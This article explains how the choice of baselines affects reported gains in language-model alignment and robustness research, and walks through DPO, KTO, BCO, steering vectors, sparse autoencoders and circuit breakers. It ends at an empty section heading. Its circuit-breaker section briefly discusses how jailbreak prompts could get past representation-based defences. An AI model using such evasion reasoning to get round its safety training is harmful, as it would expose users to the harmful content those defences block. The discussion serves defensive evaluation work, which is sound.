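# Choice of baselines in comparing language-model alignment and robustness methods

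## What a baseline is and how a weak one inflates a gain

In machine learning, a baseline is the model or method against which researchers measure a new one. The gain is the difference between the two scores:

$$\text{gain} = \text{score of the new method} - \text{score of the baseline}$$

Most claims of progress with language models are comparisons. An alignment method changes a language model so that its answers come closer to what people want from it. A robustness method makes the model hold up against prompts written to break it. In either field, a paper typically reports that its method raised a score, or lowered the share of attacks that succeed, relative to something else. The people who propose the method choose this point of comparison, which is called the baseline.

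The choice of baseline can affect a reported gain more than the method does. *AutoTuneBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that speed up the software on which language models run, gives a clear example. One tuned routine ran 10.6 times as fast as the naive file the agent started from, but only 2.03 times as fast as the fair baseline, the version that the search actually improved on.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a baseline as an experimental control, which makes it the counterpart of the untreated group in a drug trial. In reinforcement learning, the word also has an unrelated technical meaning: a number that the training algorithm subtracts from the reward for an answer, so that the model learns from how much better than usual the answer was. In the algorithm REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, for example, this number is the average reward of the model's other answers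 to the same prompt (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, 2025). This kind of baseline steadies training and is not used to judge whether one method beats another.

### The stages of training

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large corpus. Developers then usually train it further in two stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they train the model to reproduce good answers to prompts. The second stage often uses preference pairs, which are two answers to the same prompt, with a label showing which one a person or another model judged better.

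Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a model directly on such pairs. It makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse one, and measures the change against a reference model, a copy of the model that stays fixed during training. The parameter β sets the trade-off between fitting the pairs and staying close to the reference model. Other preference methods use other loss functions (the formulas that training minimises), but many keep the reference model.

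Sun and colleagues note that the reference model is usually the SFT model, which is also where preference training starts. The same checkpoint is very often the baseline too, so a rushed SFT stage leaves more room for later training to improve on the baseline.

### Five kinds of baseline

Which baseline a paper needs depends on what it claims. The table takes a new variant of DPO as its example.

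| Baseline | Question | For a new variant of DPO |
|---|---|---|
| The starting model | Did the method improve the model at all? | The SFT model before preference training |
| A cheap alternative | Would something simpler have done as well? | A better prompt, or SFT on good answers |
| The method being modified | Does the modification help? | Plain DPO |
| The strongest rival with the same data and access | Is there a reason to switch to this method? | The best existing method that can use the same pairs |
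| A control without the active ingredient | Does the gain come from the part that gets the credit? | The same training with the preference marks shuffled |

The starting model is the easiest of these to beat. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters with several methods and tested it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The starting model solved 31.2% of them and DPO raised this to 49.1%, a gain of 17.9 points. Plain SFT from the same starting model reached 54.4%, so DPO scored 5.3 points lower than the simpler method. A reader who saw only the 17.9-point gain would not guess this. The comparison is imperfect because SFT learned from correct worked solutions, while DPO learned from pairs built from the model's own attempts. The order also reverses at 7 billion parameters.

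Simple alternatives also do well in other fields. *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (2026) reports that automatically built simple models matched or beat the published deep-learning method on 12 of 36 tasks.

The strongest rival to a new method is often not the method it modifies. A variant may beat plain DPO and still lose to a method from another family. The rival must also have the same data and access as the new method, because access can determine which one wins. In an experiment by Sun and colleagues on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, every method was judged by a large reward model (a model that scores answers). DPO, trained on pairs labelled by that reward model, beat the SFT model's answers on 70.5% of test prompts. An online method, which has the model write new answers during training and learns from their scores, reached 78.6% when it could use the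 reward model throughout training, but 57.3% when it had only the labelled pairs and had to learn a substitute reward model from them.

A control without the active ingredient keeps every part of a method except the one that is supposed to produce the gain. In graph learning, for example, methods make predictions about items in a network from each item's own features and from the links between items. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), the plainest kind of neural network, ignores the links. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (Ritzert, 2026) collected published results and found that on Cornell, a popular dataset, the best known MLP result beat every other method in 57.3% of the papers that used the dataset. This is a demanding comparison, because the best MLP result could come from any paper of any year. Still, if a method that uses the links loses to one that ignores them, its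 results don't show that the links help. For a steering vector, a direction that researchers add to a model's internal activations to change its behaviour, the corresponding control is a random direction of the same length.

A milder version varies the ingredient instead of removing it. Sun and colleagues raised the number of answers per prompt from two to four, kept everything else the same, and saw no significant improvement. If they had changed the loss and the data together, nobody could have told what the extra answers contributed. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) criticizes papers that propose many tweaks at once without testing them separately, since the gain may simply come from extensive tuning.

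### What has to be equal

For the gain to belong to the method, five things have to match on both sides:

- The starting model, because a method that begins from a better checkpoint inherits its score.
- The data, in amount and in quality. Gold solutions and a model's own attempts are different data even when they cover the same problems.
- The compute, including whatever the method spends on generating answers during training.
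- The tuning budget, meaning the number of settings (learning rate, loss parameters, prompts) that researchers try for a method before they report its best result.
- The evaluation, down to the prompt format and the rule for reading an answer out of the model's text.

The last item can reverse a result. At 3 billion parameters, Li's starting model scored 10.7% on GSM8K under strict scoring, which accepted only answers in the expected format, and 62.9% under flexible scoring, which searched the text more loosely for an answer. SFT raised the strict score to 18.4%, a gain of 7.7 points. Li reports that after SFT the strict and flexible scores still differed by 26.2 points, which puts the fine-tuned model's flexible score around 44 or 45%, well below the starting model's 62.9%. Both rules apply equally to the two models, but the strict one mostly measures whether a model has learned the format.

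### Identical settings and equal tuning budgets

Two methods have equal tuning budgets when each gets the same number of attempts and keeps the values that suit it best. Many comparisons instead train both methods with the same learning rate and the same β, which seems fair but limits both to one set of values.

Identical settings can still favor one method, because someone has to choose them and different methods work best at different settings. If a new method works best at a high learning rate and the baseline at a low one, running both at the high rate puts the baseline at a disadvantage, even though the comparison looks fair. This can happen unintentionally. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) gives the example of researchers who choose a learning-rate schedule that works well with their new technique without knowing how well it suits the baselines.

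Parameters with the same name may work differently in different methods. Li used β = 0.1 for both DPO and SimPO, a variant that drops the reference model and divides each answer's log-probability by its length, so β multiplies numbers of quite different sizes in the two formulas. Li concedes that tuning each variant separately could close some of the gaps between methods, but doubts that it would change the overall picture. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) instead tried at least six values of β and four learning rates for every method.

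Even with equal tuning budgets, a method with more hyperparameters is searched less thoroughly, because twenty trials cover two hyperparameters better than they cover four. The range of values tried also matters. If the best value found is at the edge of the range, the range was probably too narrow.

Now take a case with numbers. A new method scores 60 after careful tuning. Its inventors run the baseline with settings borrowed from an earlier paper, which used another model, and it scores 45. They report a gain of 15 points. Someone else then tunes the baseline on the model in question, and it scores 57:

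$$60 - 45 = \underbrace{(60 - 57)}_{\text{method}} + \underbrace{(57 - 45)}_{\text{tuning}} = 3 + 12$$

The gain is 3 points, and the other 12 came from tuning only one of the two methods. The new method's performance is unchanged, and a 3-point gain may be worth having, but it supports a much smaller claim.

Differences of this size do occur with DPO. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models over a grid of learning rates and β values and compared their answers using Elo ratings. At 4 billion parameters, the best setting rated about 295 points above the worst, so it would win about 84.5% of head-to-head comparisons against it. That gap was larger than DPO's 176-point improvement over the SFT model, and the worst settings fell below the SFT model.

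Borrowed settings performed badly in the same study. Mahadik and colleagues found that the best setting at 1.7 billion parameters was the worst at 4 billion, among the nine settings common to all model sizes. Settings chosen on one preference dataset were also the worst of the nine on another, at both 8 and 14 billion parameters. They trained with each setting only once, so some of the ranking is due to chance, but a researcher who copies β from a paper about another model has little reason to expect a fair baseline.

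Researchers usually defend leaving baselines untuned on grounds of cost, since tuning every baseline multiplies the cost of a study and spends the money on other people's methods. Mahadik and colleagues found that short runs can weed out poor settings at lower cost. After roughly 30% of training, the ranking of settings already resembled the final one, with rank correlations between 0.63 and 0.90 depending on model size. The loss on held-out preference pairs takes even less compute to measure, but it was a bad guide, and at the smallest model size, choosing by it gave the worst setting for chat quality.

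### The best of ten runs

Tuning has a side effect that has nothing to do with finding better settings. Every additional run is another chance to be lucky.

Suppose that two methods are equally good, with a true score of $\mu$, and that each measured score carries an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2 points. Researchers run the new method ten times and report the best score. They run the baseline once. The baseline's expected score is $\mu$. For ten draws from a standard normal distribution, the expected value of the largest is about 1.54, so the expected gain is

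$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max(S_1, \dots, S_{10})\right] - \mu \approx 2 \times 1.54 \approx 3.1 \text{ points.}$$

This gain is as large as the real gain in the tuning example, even though the method here is no better than the baseline. Reporting the best of two runs would give a gain of 1.1 points, and the best of a hundred would give 5.0. If the baseline also gets ten runs, both reported scores are too high by 3.1 points and the expected gain is zero. Trying ten settings that make no real difference has the same effect as repeating one setting ten times, which is another reason to match tuning budgets.

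An error of 2 points is not unusual. If a model gets half the questions right on a 625-question test, the standard error is 2 points. When Li repeated plain DPO with five random seeds, the standard deviation was 2.3 points.

The standard remedy is to choose the run on one set of data and report its score on another. Write $S_i = \mu + e_i$ for the score of run $i$ on the data used for choosing, and $T_i = \mu + f_i$ for its score on separate test data. The researchers pick the run $i^*$ with the highest $S_i$. In doing so they pick a large $e_i$, which is why $S_{i^*}$ comes out about 3.1 points too high. The errors $f_i$ come from other questions, and picking a large $e_i$ does nothing to make $f_i$ large. Therefore

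$$\mathbb{E}[T_{i^*}] = \mu + \mathbb{E}[f_{i^*}] = \mu,$$

and the expected gain over the baseline is zero again.

This argument covers measurement error, but some of the variation between runs can be real. Another random seed yields a slightly different model, and a model that had a lucky seed stays good on new questions. If half of the variance in the example came from training, separate test data would still leave about 1.5 of the 3.1 points. To remove those points, researchers have to retrain the chosen setting from scratch, preferably several times, and average the results.

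Sun and colleagues took both precautions with their 8-billion-parameter models. They chose settings and checkpoints on 1,024 validation prompts, retrained with the best setting three times, using a new data order each time, and reported averages on 1,024 different prompts. DPO's win rate was 71.9% on the validation prompts and 70.5% on the test prompts. The drop is in the expected direction but within the margins of error. For the 70-billion-parameter models, they had the resources for only one run each.

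### Weak baselines in other fields

These problems appeared in other branches of machine learning before they appeared in language-model alignment. For years, papers on metric learning, which trains networks to place similar images close together, reported steady improvements over the original method, the contrastive loss. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) recounts that when researchers tuned the old and new methods with equal care, all of them performed about equally well.

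Ritzert's survey of graph learning measured how common this still is. Of 885 papers, 67.1% contained at least one result for which another paper had already published a significantly better value with the same method. That share probably overstates the problem, because the average paper contributed about 31 results, Ritzert did not correct for testing so many at once, and the comparison value was the highest of many recorded scores. A language model also extracted the numbers, and some of them may come from incompatible protocols. Ritzert's second measurement is a better guide to severity. It is the share of the gap between a method's reported score and the best score of any method on that dataset that closes when the method gets its best published value. In the tuning example above, if 60 were the best score of any method, 12 of the 15 points would close, or 80%. At least half the gap closed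 in 38.5% of Ritzert's cases.

Researchers who follow *REFORMS* (2023), a reporting standard for science that uses machine learning, describe how they trained and optimised their baselines. This makes weak baselines easier to spot but gives researchers no incentive to build strong ones. *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines* (2019) compared two standard datasets for recommending films. The published baselines were misleading for many years on ML10M but sound on the Netflix Prize dataset. The explanation offered is that improving existing methods was the surest way to climb the Netflix Prize leaderboard, whereas a researcher who improved an old method by the same amount on ML10M would have had trouble publishing the result.

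## How binary-feedback and internal-representation methods work

The baselines a new method should be compared with depend on the data it learns from and the part of the model it changes. Binary-feedback methods learn from individual answers labeled desirable or undesirable, for example by a user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They adjust the model's weights, as DPO does. Internal-representation methods change activations, the vectors of numbers that a model computes at each layer for each token (a word or part of a word). Some add a vector to the activations while the model runs and leave the weights unchanged. Others retrain the weights to produce different activations.

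### The DPO loss

DPO is the usual point of comparison for binary-feedback methods, and they reuse most of its parts. Let $x$ be a prompt and $y$ an answer. The model in training gives the answer a probability $\pi_\theta(y|x)$, and the fixed reference model gives it $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$. The log-ratio of the two,

$$r(x,y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)},$$

measures how far training has moved that answer. It is zero when the two models agree. A value of 2 means that the answer has become $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as probable as it was under the reference model. This quantity is also known as the implied reward, because it takes the place of the score that a separate reward model would give.

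For a preference pair with a better answer $y_w$ and a worse answer $y_l$, the DPO loss is

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\, r(x,y_w) - \beta\, r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, which DPO uses as the probability that the first answer is better. At the start of training, both log-ratios are zero and the loss is $\log 2 \approx 0.693$. The loss falls as the first answer's log-ratio rises above the second's. With a small β, the log-ratios must move far apart before the loss flattens out, so the model can drift further from the reference.

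### The KTO loss

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, removed the second answer. Without it, the loss needs some other standard for deciding whether a log-ratio is high or low, and Kahneman-Tversky Optimization uses a reference point $z_0$. The value of an answer is

$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\, \sigma\big(\beta(r(x,y) - z_0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable} \\ \lambda_U\, \sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - r(x,y))\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable} \end{cases}$$

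and the loss is the average of $\lambda_y - v(x,y)$ over all labelled answers, where $\lambda_y$ is whichever of the two weights applies. Subtracting from $\lambda_y$ only keeps the loss above zero. Training therefore raises the log-ratios of desirable answers above $z_0$ and lowers those of undesirable answers below it.

In principle, $z_0$ is the average log-ratio of the answers that the model would now write itself (the KL divergence from the reference model). Computing it that way would mean generating answers throughout training, which is slow. Ethayarajh and colleagues use a shortcut. They take a small batch of $m$ prompts with their answers and match each prompt with the answer to the next one, and the last prompt with the first answer. Then they average the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs:

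$$\hat z_0 = \max\left(0,\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i+1}|x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{i+1}|x_i)}\right), \qquad y_{m+1} = y_1.$$

If a batch of four has mismatched log-ratios of 1.4, −0.6, 0.9 and 0.3, their average gives $\hat z_0 = 0.5$. If the average is negative, the estimate is 0. Matched answers would give a poor estimate because people chose many of them as clear examples of good or bad answers, and their log-ratios are unusually large. The estimate requires an extra pass through the model and at least two examples per batch. Training treats $z_0$ as a constant and doesn't optimize it directly.

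The reference point $z_0$ is meant to stop a model from reducing the loss through a blunt change that makes many answers more probable, including a good one. Such a change raises $z_0$ along with $r$, so the loss stays the same.

The parameter β does much the same job as in DPO. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ set how much desirable and undesirable answers count, and their main practical use is to correct for unequal numbers. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing them so that

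$$1 \le \frac{\lambda_D\, n_D}{\lambda_U\, n_U} \le \frac{3}{2},$$

where $n_D$ and $n_U$ are the numbers of answers of each kind. With one desirable answer for every ten undesirable ones, $\lambda_U = 1$ goes with a $\lambda_D$ between 10 and 15.

KTO is named after Kahneman and Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people judge gambles. In that theory, people measure outcomes against a reference point and are loss averse, with the median person weighing a loss 2.25 times as heavily as a gain of the same size. KTO keeps the reference point but makes little use of loss aversion as people normally run it, because its default weights for gains and losses are equal and the recommended range gives slightly more weight to gains.

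KTO nearly ignores answers at the flat ends of the logistic curve, because its gradient for an answer is proportional to $\sigma(1-\sigma)$, which is 0.25 in the middle of the curve and below 0.007 once $\beta(r - z_0)$ reaches 5 or −5. This helps if an answer labelled desirable has a very low log-ratio because the label is wrong. But if the answer is just hard to learn, KTO underfits. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest a lower β and more passes through the data.

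### Binary Classifier Optimization

Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, treat the same labels as an ordinary classification problem. Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO) uses the scaled log-ratio $\beta r$ as the score of a classifier that has to tell desirable answers from undesirable ones:

$$L_{\text{BCO}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{desirable}}\big[-\log \sigma(\beta r - \delta)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{undesirable}}\big[-\log \sigma(\delta - \beta r)\big].$$

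The reference point δ is halfway between the average scaled log-ratios of the desirable and the undesirable answers. Jung and colleagues smooth it over successive batches.

The argument for this loss is that it puts a ceiling on the DPO loss. For any numbers $a$ and $b$,

$$(1+e^{-a})(1+e^{-b}) = 1 + e^{-(a+b)} + e^{-a} + e^{-b} > 1 + e^{-(a+b)}.$$

Taking logarithms gives $-\log\sigma(a) - \log\sigma(b) > -\log\sigma(a+b)$. With $a = \beta r(x,y_w) - \delta$ and $b = \delta - \beta r(x,y_l)$, δ cancels in $a+b$, so the right-hand side is the DPO loss and the left-hand side is the BCO loss for the same two answers. The gap between the two losses comes from $e^{-a} + e^{-b}$, which is smallest when δ lies midway between the two scores, and this is the reason for BCO's choice of δ.

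BCO's upper bound on the DPO loss is a fairly weak guarantee, since lowering the bound need not lower the DPO loss itself. Jung and colleagues list this among their limitations. The proof also assumes paired answers. When users rate single answers, the data has no DPO loss for BCO to bound, so BCO is related to DPO only by analogy.

BCO keeps the logarithm that KTO leaves out, so its gradient on a desirable answer is proportional to $1-\sigma$ and doesn't fade when the score is very low. At a score of −5 relative to the reference point, BCO's gradient is about 150 times as large as KTO's. BCO also computes its reference point from the labelled answers themselves and lets it be negative, whereas KTO uses mismatched answers and sets a minimum of zero.

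Jung and colleagues argue that KTO is limited because its reference point, $z_0$, can't go below zero. They reason that the average log-ratio of the training answers should become negative as a model moves away from its reference model, so a $z_0$ that can't also become negative keeps the model too close to where it started. In one of their runs, $z_0$ collapsed to zero early on. Ethayarajh and colleagues had expected this whenever KTO follows SFT on the same desirable answers, and they consider it harmless enough that one can set $z_0 = 0$ to save computation.

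The experiments don't settle whether the reference point explains BCO's lead over KTO. Jung and colleagues found BCO ahead of KTO and about level with DPO on two paired datasets, but they used the same learning rate for all methods, $5 \times 10^{-7}$ on those datasets and $2 \times 10^{-7}$ on a third. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend starting KTO at $5 \times 10^{-6}$, ten to twenty-five times higher, because its log-ratios tend to be smaller. A learning rate that is too low would also keep KTO close to the reference model. One control supports Jung and colleagues' explanation. At the same low rate, BCO with δ fixed at zero also stayed close to the reference model and scored below full BCO. So the reference point matters at that learning rate, but KTO might have matched BCO at the rate recommended for it.

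The logarithm is also disputed. When Ethayarajh and colleagues added it to KTO without changing anything else, the GSM8K score fell by 11 points, though they tested that variant on one model and one dataset.

### Pairwise and pointwise losses

A small example brings out the main difference between DPO and KTO. Take β = 0.1, $z_0 = 0.5$ and weights of 1. The good answer has a log-ratio of 2 and the bad one −1. For DPO only the gap of 3 counts:

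$$-\log\sigma(0.1 \times 3) = 0.554.$$

KTO has a separate term for each answer, and here both happen to lie 1.5 from the reference point on the correct side:

$$1 - \sigma\big(0.1(2 - 0.5)\big) = 0.463, \qquad 1 - \sigma\big(0.1(0.5 + 1)\big) = 0.463.$$

Adding 3 to both log-ratios while holding $z_0$ fixed makes both answers about 20 times as probable as before and leaves the gap between the log-ratios unchanged. The table also includes two larger shifts.

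| Log-ratios (good, bad) | DPO loss | KTO term, good answer | KTO term, bad answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, −1 | 0.554 | 0.463 | 0.463 |
| 5, 2 | 0.554 | 0.389 | 0.537 |
| 32, 29 | 0.554 | 0.041 | 0.945 |
| −10, −13 | 0.554 | 0.741 | 0.206 |

DPO is a pairwise loss that depends only on the gap between the two answers' scores. KTO and BCO are pointwise because they score each answer separately against a reference point. In the second row, the good answer looks better under KTO than before and the bad answer looks worse, although their order and the gap between their scores haven't changed.

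The last row shows a known weakness of pairwise losses. The good answer has become $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times less probable than under the reference model, yet the DPO loss is the same as in the first row because the bad answer's probability has fallen even further. KTO's term for the good answer, by contrast, rises to 0.741.

In the third row, the bad answer is far too probable and its KTO loss is close to 1. But it sits on the flat part of the loss curve, so KTO pushes it down only about a fifth as hard as in the first row. DPO's push depends only on the gap and is the same in every row.

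Holding $z_0$ fixed is a restrictive assumption here. If every log-ratio in the dataset rose by 3, BCO's δ would rise by 0.3 and its loss would not change. KTO's $z_0$ would also rise if the shift included the mismatched answers. Pointwise losses do react to a shift confined to one prompt, because a reference point averaged over many prompts barely changes. A pairwise loss compares two answers to the same prompt, so any shift common to both cancels.

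The pointwise form doesn't require binary feedback. Gorbatovski and colleagues class several methods that train on preference pairs as pointwise, including Noise Contrastive Alignment (NCA) and APO-Zero. But when each prompt has only one answer, the loss has to be pointwise because there is no second answer to compare. If KTO beats DPO, the cause could be the pointwise form, the flat ends of the curve or the change in the data. Training a pointwise loss with DPO's logarithm on the same pairs as DPO helps to separate these explanations.

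Preference pairs and binary labels can give methods different information about the same prompts and answers. Jung and colleagues made both kinds of data from HelpSteer2, which has two answers per prompt and rates the helpfulness of each from 0 to 4. For DPO, they dropped ties and marked the higher-rated answer as preferred. For KTO and BCO, they labeled a 4 as a thumbs-up and anything lower as a thumbs-down. Of the resulting 14,442 labels, 38.65% were thumbs-up. Because ties were dropped, no pair contains two 4s, so in about 23% of the pairs both answers must have received a thumbs-down. DPO learns from such a pair that one answer is better, while KTO and BCO try to make both less likely. In the remaining pairs, the binary labels also show that the better answer got the top rating, which the DPO data leaves out.

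### Steering with a difference in means

Internal-representation methods assume that a model represents many concepts as directions in its activation space. If so, moving an activation along a concept's direction should make the concept more prominent in the output. The simplest way to estimate this direction, called a steering vector, is to subtract one average activation from another.

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, a benchmark of methods for controlling language models, did this with 144 short examples per concept. In half of them the response contained the concept, for instance the Golden Gate Bridge, and in the other half the model answered normally. They ran the model on all of these texts and recorded the activations at one layer. The steering vector is

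$$\mathbf{w} = \frac{1}{|H^+|}\sum_{h \in H^+} h \;-\; \frac{1}{|H^-|}\sum_{h \in H^-} h,$$

where $H^+$ holds the activations from texts with the concept and $H^-$ those from texts without it. Wu and colleagues scale $\mathbf{w}$ to length 1. To steer, they replace each activation $h$ at that layer by $h + \alpha\mathbf{w}$ while the model writes. The strength α is a hyperparameter and needs tuning, as β does in DPO.

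Real activations have thousands of dimensions, but this example uses two. Suppose the texts with the concept give the activations (3, 6) and (5, 4), with mean (4, 5), and the texts without it give (0, 2) and (2, 0), with mean (1, 1). The difference between the means is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives $\mathbf{w} = (0.6, 0.8)$. The dot product $h \cdot \mathbf{w}$ measures how strongly an activation $h$ expresses the concept. It is 6.4 for the first mean and 1.4 for the second.

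Now the model, in the middle of an answer, computes $h = (1, 0)$, which scores 0.6. Steering with α = 5 gives

$$(1, 0) + 5 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (4, 4),$$

which scores 5.6, close to the texts that contain the concept. The control with another direction of the same length works out differently. Adding $5 \times (0.8, -0.6)$ moves the activation just as far, to (5, −3), but its score stays at 0.6.

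The example also shows how steering can fail. With α = 20 the activation lands at (13, 16), far from any activation the model produced on real text, and later layers may no longer process it properly. Moderate strengths also have side effects. If the horizontal axis stood for a formal tone, steering with α = 5 would have raised formality by 3 along with the concept.

The two sets of texts may also differ in ways other than the concept. Wu and colleagues wrote each concept's positive examples in a single genre (text, code or mathematics) and drew the negative ones from all three, mostly from text. For a programming concept, the difference in means therefore includes some of the difference between code and prose.

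### Steering with a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds directions without labelled examples. It is a small network that researchers train on a model's activations at one layer. It rewrites each activation $h$ as a weighted sum of directions $\mathbf{d}_k$ from a long list:

$$h \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_k f_k(h)\, \mathbf{d}_k, \qquad f_k(h) \ge 0,$$

where $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant. The list has many more directions than $h$ has dimensions, and training rewards a close match together with a penalty for using many of them. In its simplest form the penalty is proportional to the sum of the $f_k$.

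In two dimensions, suppose the list of directions contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the constant is zero. The activation (3, 4) is 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, which gives a penalty of 7. It is also 5 times the third direction, which gives a penalty of 5. The penalty therefore favours the description with one active feature. Researchers hope that single features found this way correspond to concepts that people recognise.

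Another language model then reads texts on which a feature is active and writes a short description of it. To steer, a researcher searches the descriptions for the concept and adds the matching direction:

$$h' = h + \alpha\, \mathbf{d}_k.$$

Some researchers instead fix $f_k$ at a chosen value. If the feature is (0.6, 0.8), adding it has the same effect as adding the difference-in-means vector above. The difference-in-means method computes its direction from examples of each concept, while an SAE is trained once on a large amount of unlabelled text and then provides thousands of directions.

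The SAE's training doesn't take into account what the model writes, so a feature can respond reliably to a concept in the input but do little to produce it in the output. A feature's description may also be wrong or too broad, and there is no list of true features to check it against. Wu and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which SAEs and several other steering methods gained control over the output but weakened the model's general abilities.

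### The circuit-breaker loss

Circuit breakers defend against prompts that trick a model into harmful answers. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) observe in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* that such prompts can take endlessly many forms, while the harmful answers have more in common. They therefore train the model so that its internal representations of harmful content turn away from their original direction.

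The method needs two sets of text, one harmful and one benign, and two copies of the model. One copy stays frozen. The other receives small trainable matrices (LoRA adapters) on top of its weights. Write $\text{rep}_0(x)$ for the frozen copy's representation of a text and $\text{rep}(x)$ for the trained copy's. For a harmful text $x_s$ and a benign text $x_r$, the two losses are

$$L_s = \max\big(0,\ \cos(\text{rep}_0(x_s), \text{rep}(x_s))\big), \qquad L_r = \lVert \text{rep}_0(x_r) - \text{rep}(x_r) \rVert_2.$$

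The rerouting loss $L_s$ uses the cosine of the angle between the old and new representations. If the old one is (3, 4) and the new one is (4, 3), the cosine is 0.96, so the representation has barely turned. If the new one is (−4, 3), the two are at right angles and the loss is zero, and turning further does not lower it. The retain loss $L_r$ is the distance a benign representation has moved, so any movement raises it above zero.

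The total loss at step $t$ of $T$ is

$$L = \alpha\left(1 - \frac{t}{2T}\right) L_s + \alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\, L_r.$$

The constant α scales the whole loss. Training begins with almost all the weight on rerouting and ends with equal weight on both parts.

Neither part specifies what the model should write instead of the harmful answer, so the result can be a refusal or incoherent text. Zou and colleagues considered sending harmful representations toward a refusal direction but left that for later work. They tried sending them toward a random direction, but the version with a large random vector needed extensive tuning, and they found the right-angle version the best compromise between robustness and ability.

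Zou and colleagues removed the user's request from the harmful examples and kept only the answer, because a model that already refuses harmful requests would otherwise represent a refusal instead of the harmful content. Their benign set included ordinary conversations and harmless requests that sound dangerous. For Llama 3, they also added refusals to this set so that the model would keep its existing ability to refuse.

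Zou and colleagues call the defence attack-agnostic because, they argue, a harmful output has the same representation whichever attack produced it. The claim depends on how well the harmful training set covers the content attackers want. An attack that produces the same content through representations unlike those in the training set could get past the defence, and the defence may worsen responses to benign requests close to the harmful set.

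### The families side by side

| | DPO | KTO and BCO | Difference-in-means steering | SAE steering | Circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data needed | Preference pairs | Single answers with a good or bad label | Texts with and without the concept | Unlabelled text in bulk, then descriptions of features | Harmful and benign texts |
| Access needed | Weights, during training | Weights, during training | Activations, while the model runs | Activations, while the model runs, and an SAE for that layer | Weights and activations, during training |
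| Do weights change? | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Extra cost at run time | None | None | One vector addition per token and layer | The same, or more if the SAE has to run | None |
| What training optimises | The gap between two answers | Each answer's distance from a reference point | Nothing; researchers only tune the strength | Reconstruction with few active features | The angle of harmful representations and the distance of benign ones |
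| Characteristic failures | Good answers lose probability as long as bad ones lose more | Poor reference point; KTO also underfits hard examples | Side effects on related concepts; broken text at high strength | Misleading descriptions; features that detect a concept without producing it | Harmful content unlike the training set; damage to similar benign requests |

The table's columns overlap more than they appear to. Training with any loss on a model's outputs changes its weights, and therefore its activations. Zou and colleagues say that ordinary refusal training creates internal states of refusal, but that an attacker who gets past them can still reach the harmful states.

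The same data can serve several methods. KTO needs answers labelled thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the same answers can produce a steering vector, which is the average activation over the good answers minus the average over the bad ones. Wu and colleagues also train a vector directly. They freeze the model, add $\mathbf{w}$ to its activations, and adjust $\mathbf{w}$ until the model gives the desired responses a high probability. This is SFT with a few thousand trainable numbers instead of billions, so the method acts on representations and optimises outputs.

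A comparison between KTO and an ordinary steering vector therefore varies the loss, the number of trainable parameters and where the method intervenes in the model at once. To test whether the location matters, a researcher could train a steering vector with the KTO loss on the same labels.

### The natural rivals of each family

A simpler alternative to a binary-feedback method is SFT on the desirable answers alone. If that does as well, the undesirable answers have contributed nothing. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adapted a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to individual users, labelling each user's own texts as desirable and other people's as undesirable. On all five writing tasks, the outputs of KTO and BCO had less single-word overlap with the users' real texts than those of SFT on each user's texts. The likely reason is that other people's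 texts are mostly fine, so training against them also suppresses features that all good texts share. Ma and colleagues' corrected method beat SFT on all five tasks.

They also describe a problem with BCO's reference point, δ, when the labels are unbalanced. Jung and colleagues define δ so that good and bad answers get equal weight, however many there are of each. If the calculation pools a whole batch instead, δ drifts toward the larger group. For example, with scaled log-ratios of 0.2 for good answers and −0.1 for bad ones, δ should be 0.05, but with nine bad answers for every good one, the pooled average would be −0.07. Anyone who runs BCO as a baseline on unbalanced labels has to check which version the code uses.

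Where preference pairs exist or can be built from ratings, DPO can be trained on the same answers and serve as a baseline. KTO and BCO are baselines for each other and for any newer method that uses binary labels. Running both takes little extra work because they accept the same data. Hugging Face's *BCO Trainer* is a ready implementation of BCO, although it is still in the experimental part of the company's training library.

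A steering method should first be compared with a prompt that asks for the same behavior. Prompting needs no access to the model's internals, and it beat every steering method in Wu and colleagues' tests. The next baseline should be SFT on the same examples, because anyone who can access an open model's activations can usually fine-tune it too. SAE steering also needs to outperform steering with the difference in means, which takes far less compute once a few dozen labelled examples are available.

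Alternatives to circuit breakers include refusal training, adversarial training (which trains the model on attacks), and filters that check the prompt or the answer. Zou and colleagues report that circuit breakers greatly lowered the attack success rate compared with refusal-trained and adversarially trained models. The closest baseline for testing whether acting on representations helps would be a model trained to refuse using the same harmful and benign texts and an ordinary loss on its outputs. All of these baselines also need a score on harmless requests, because a model that answers nothing has an attack success rate of zero.

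## The first test of KTO against DPO

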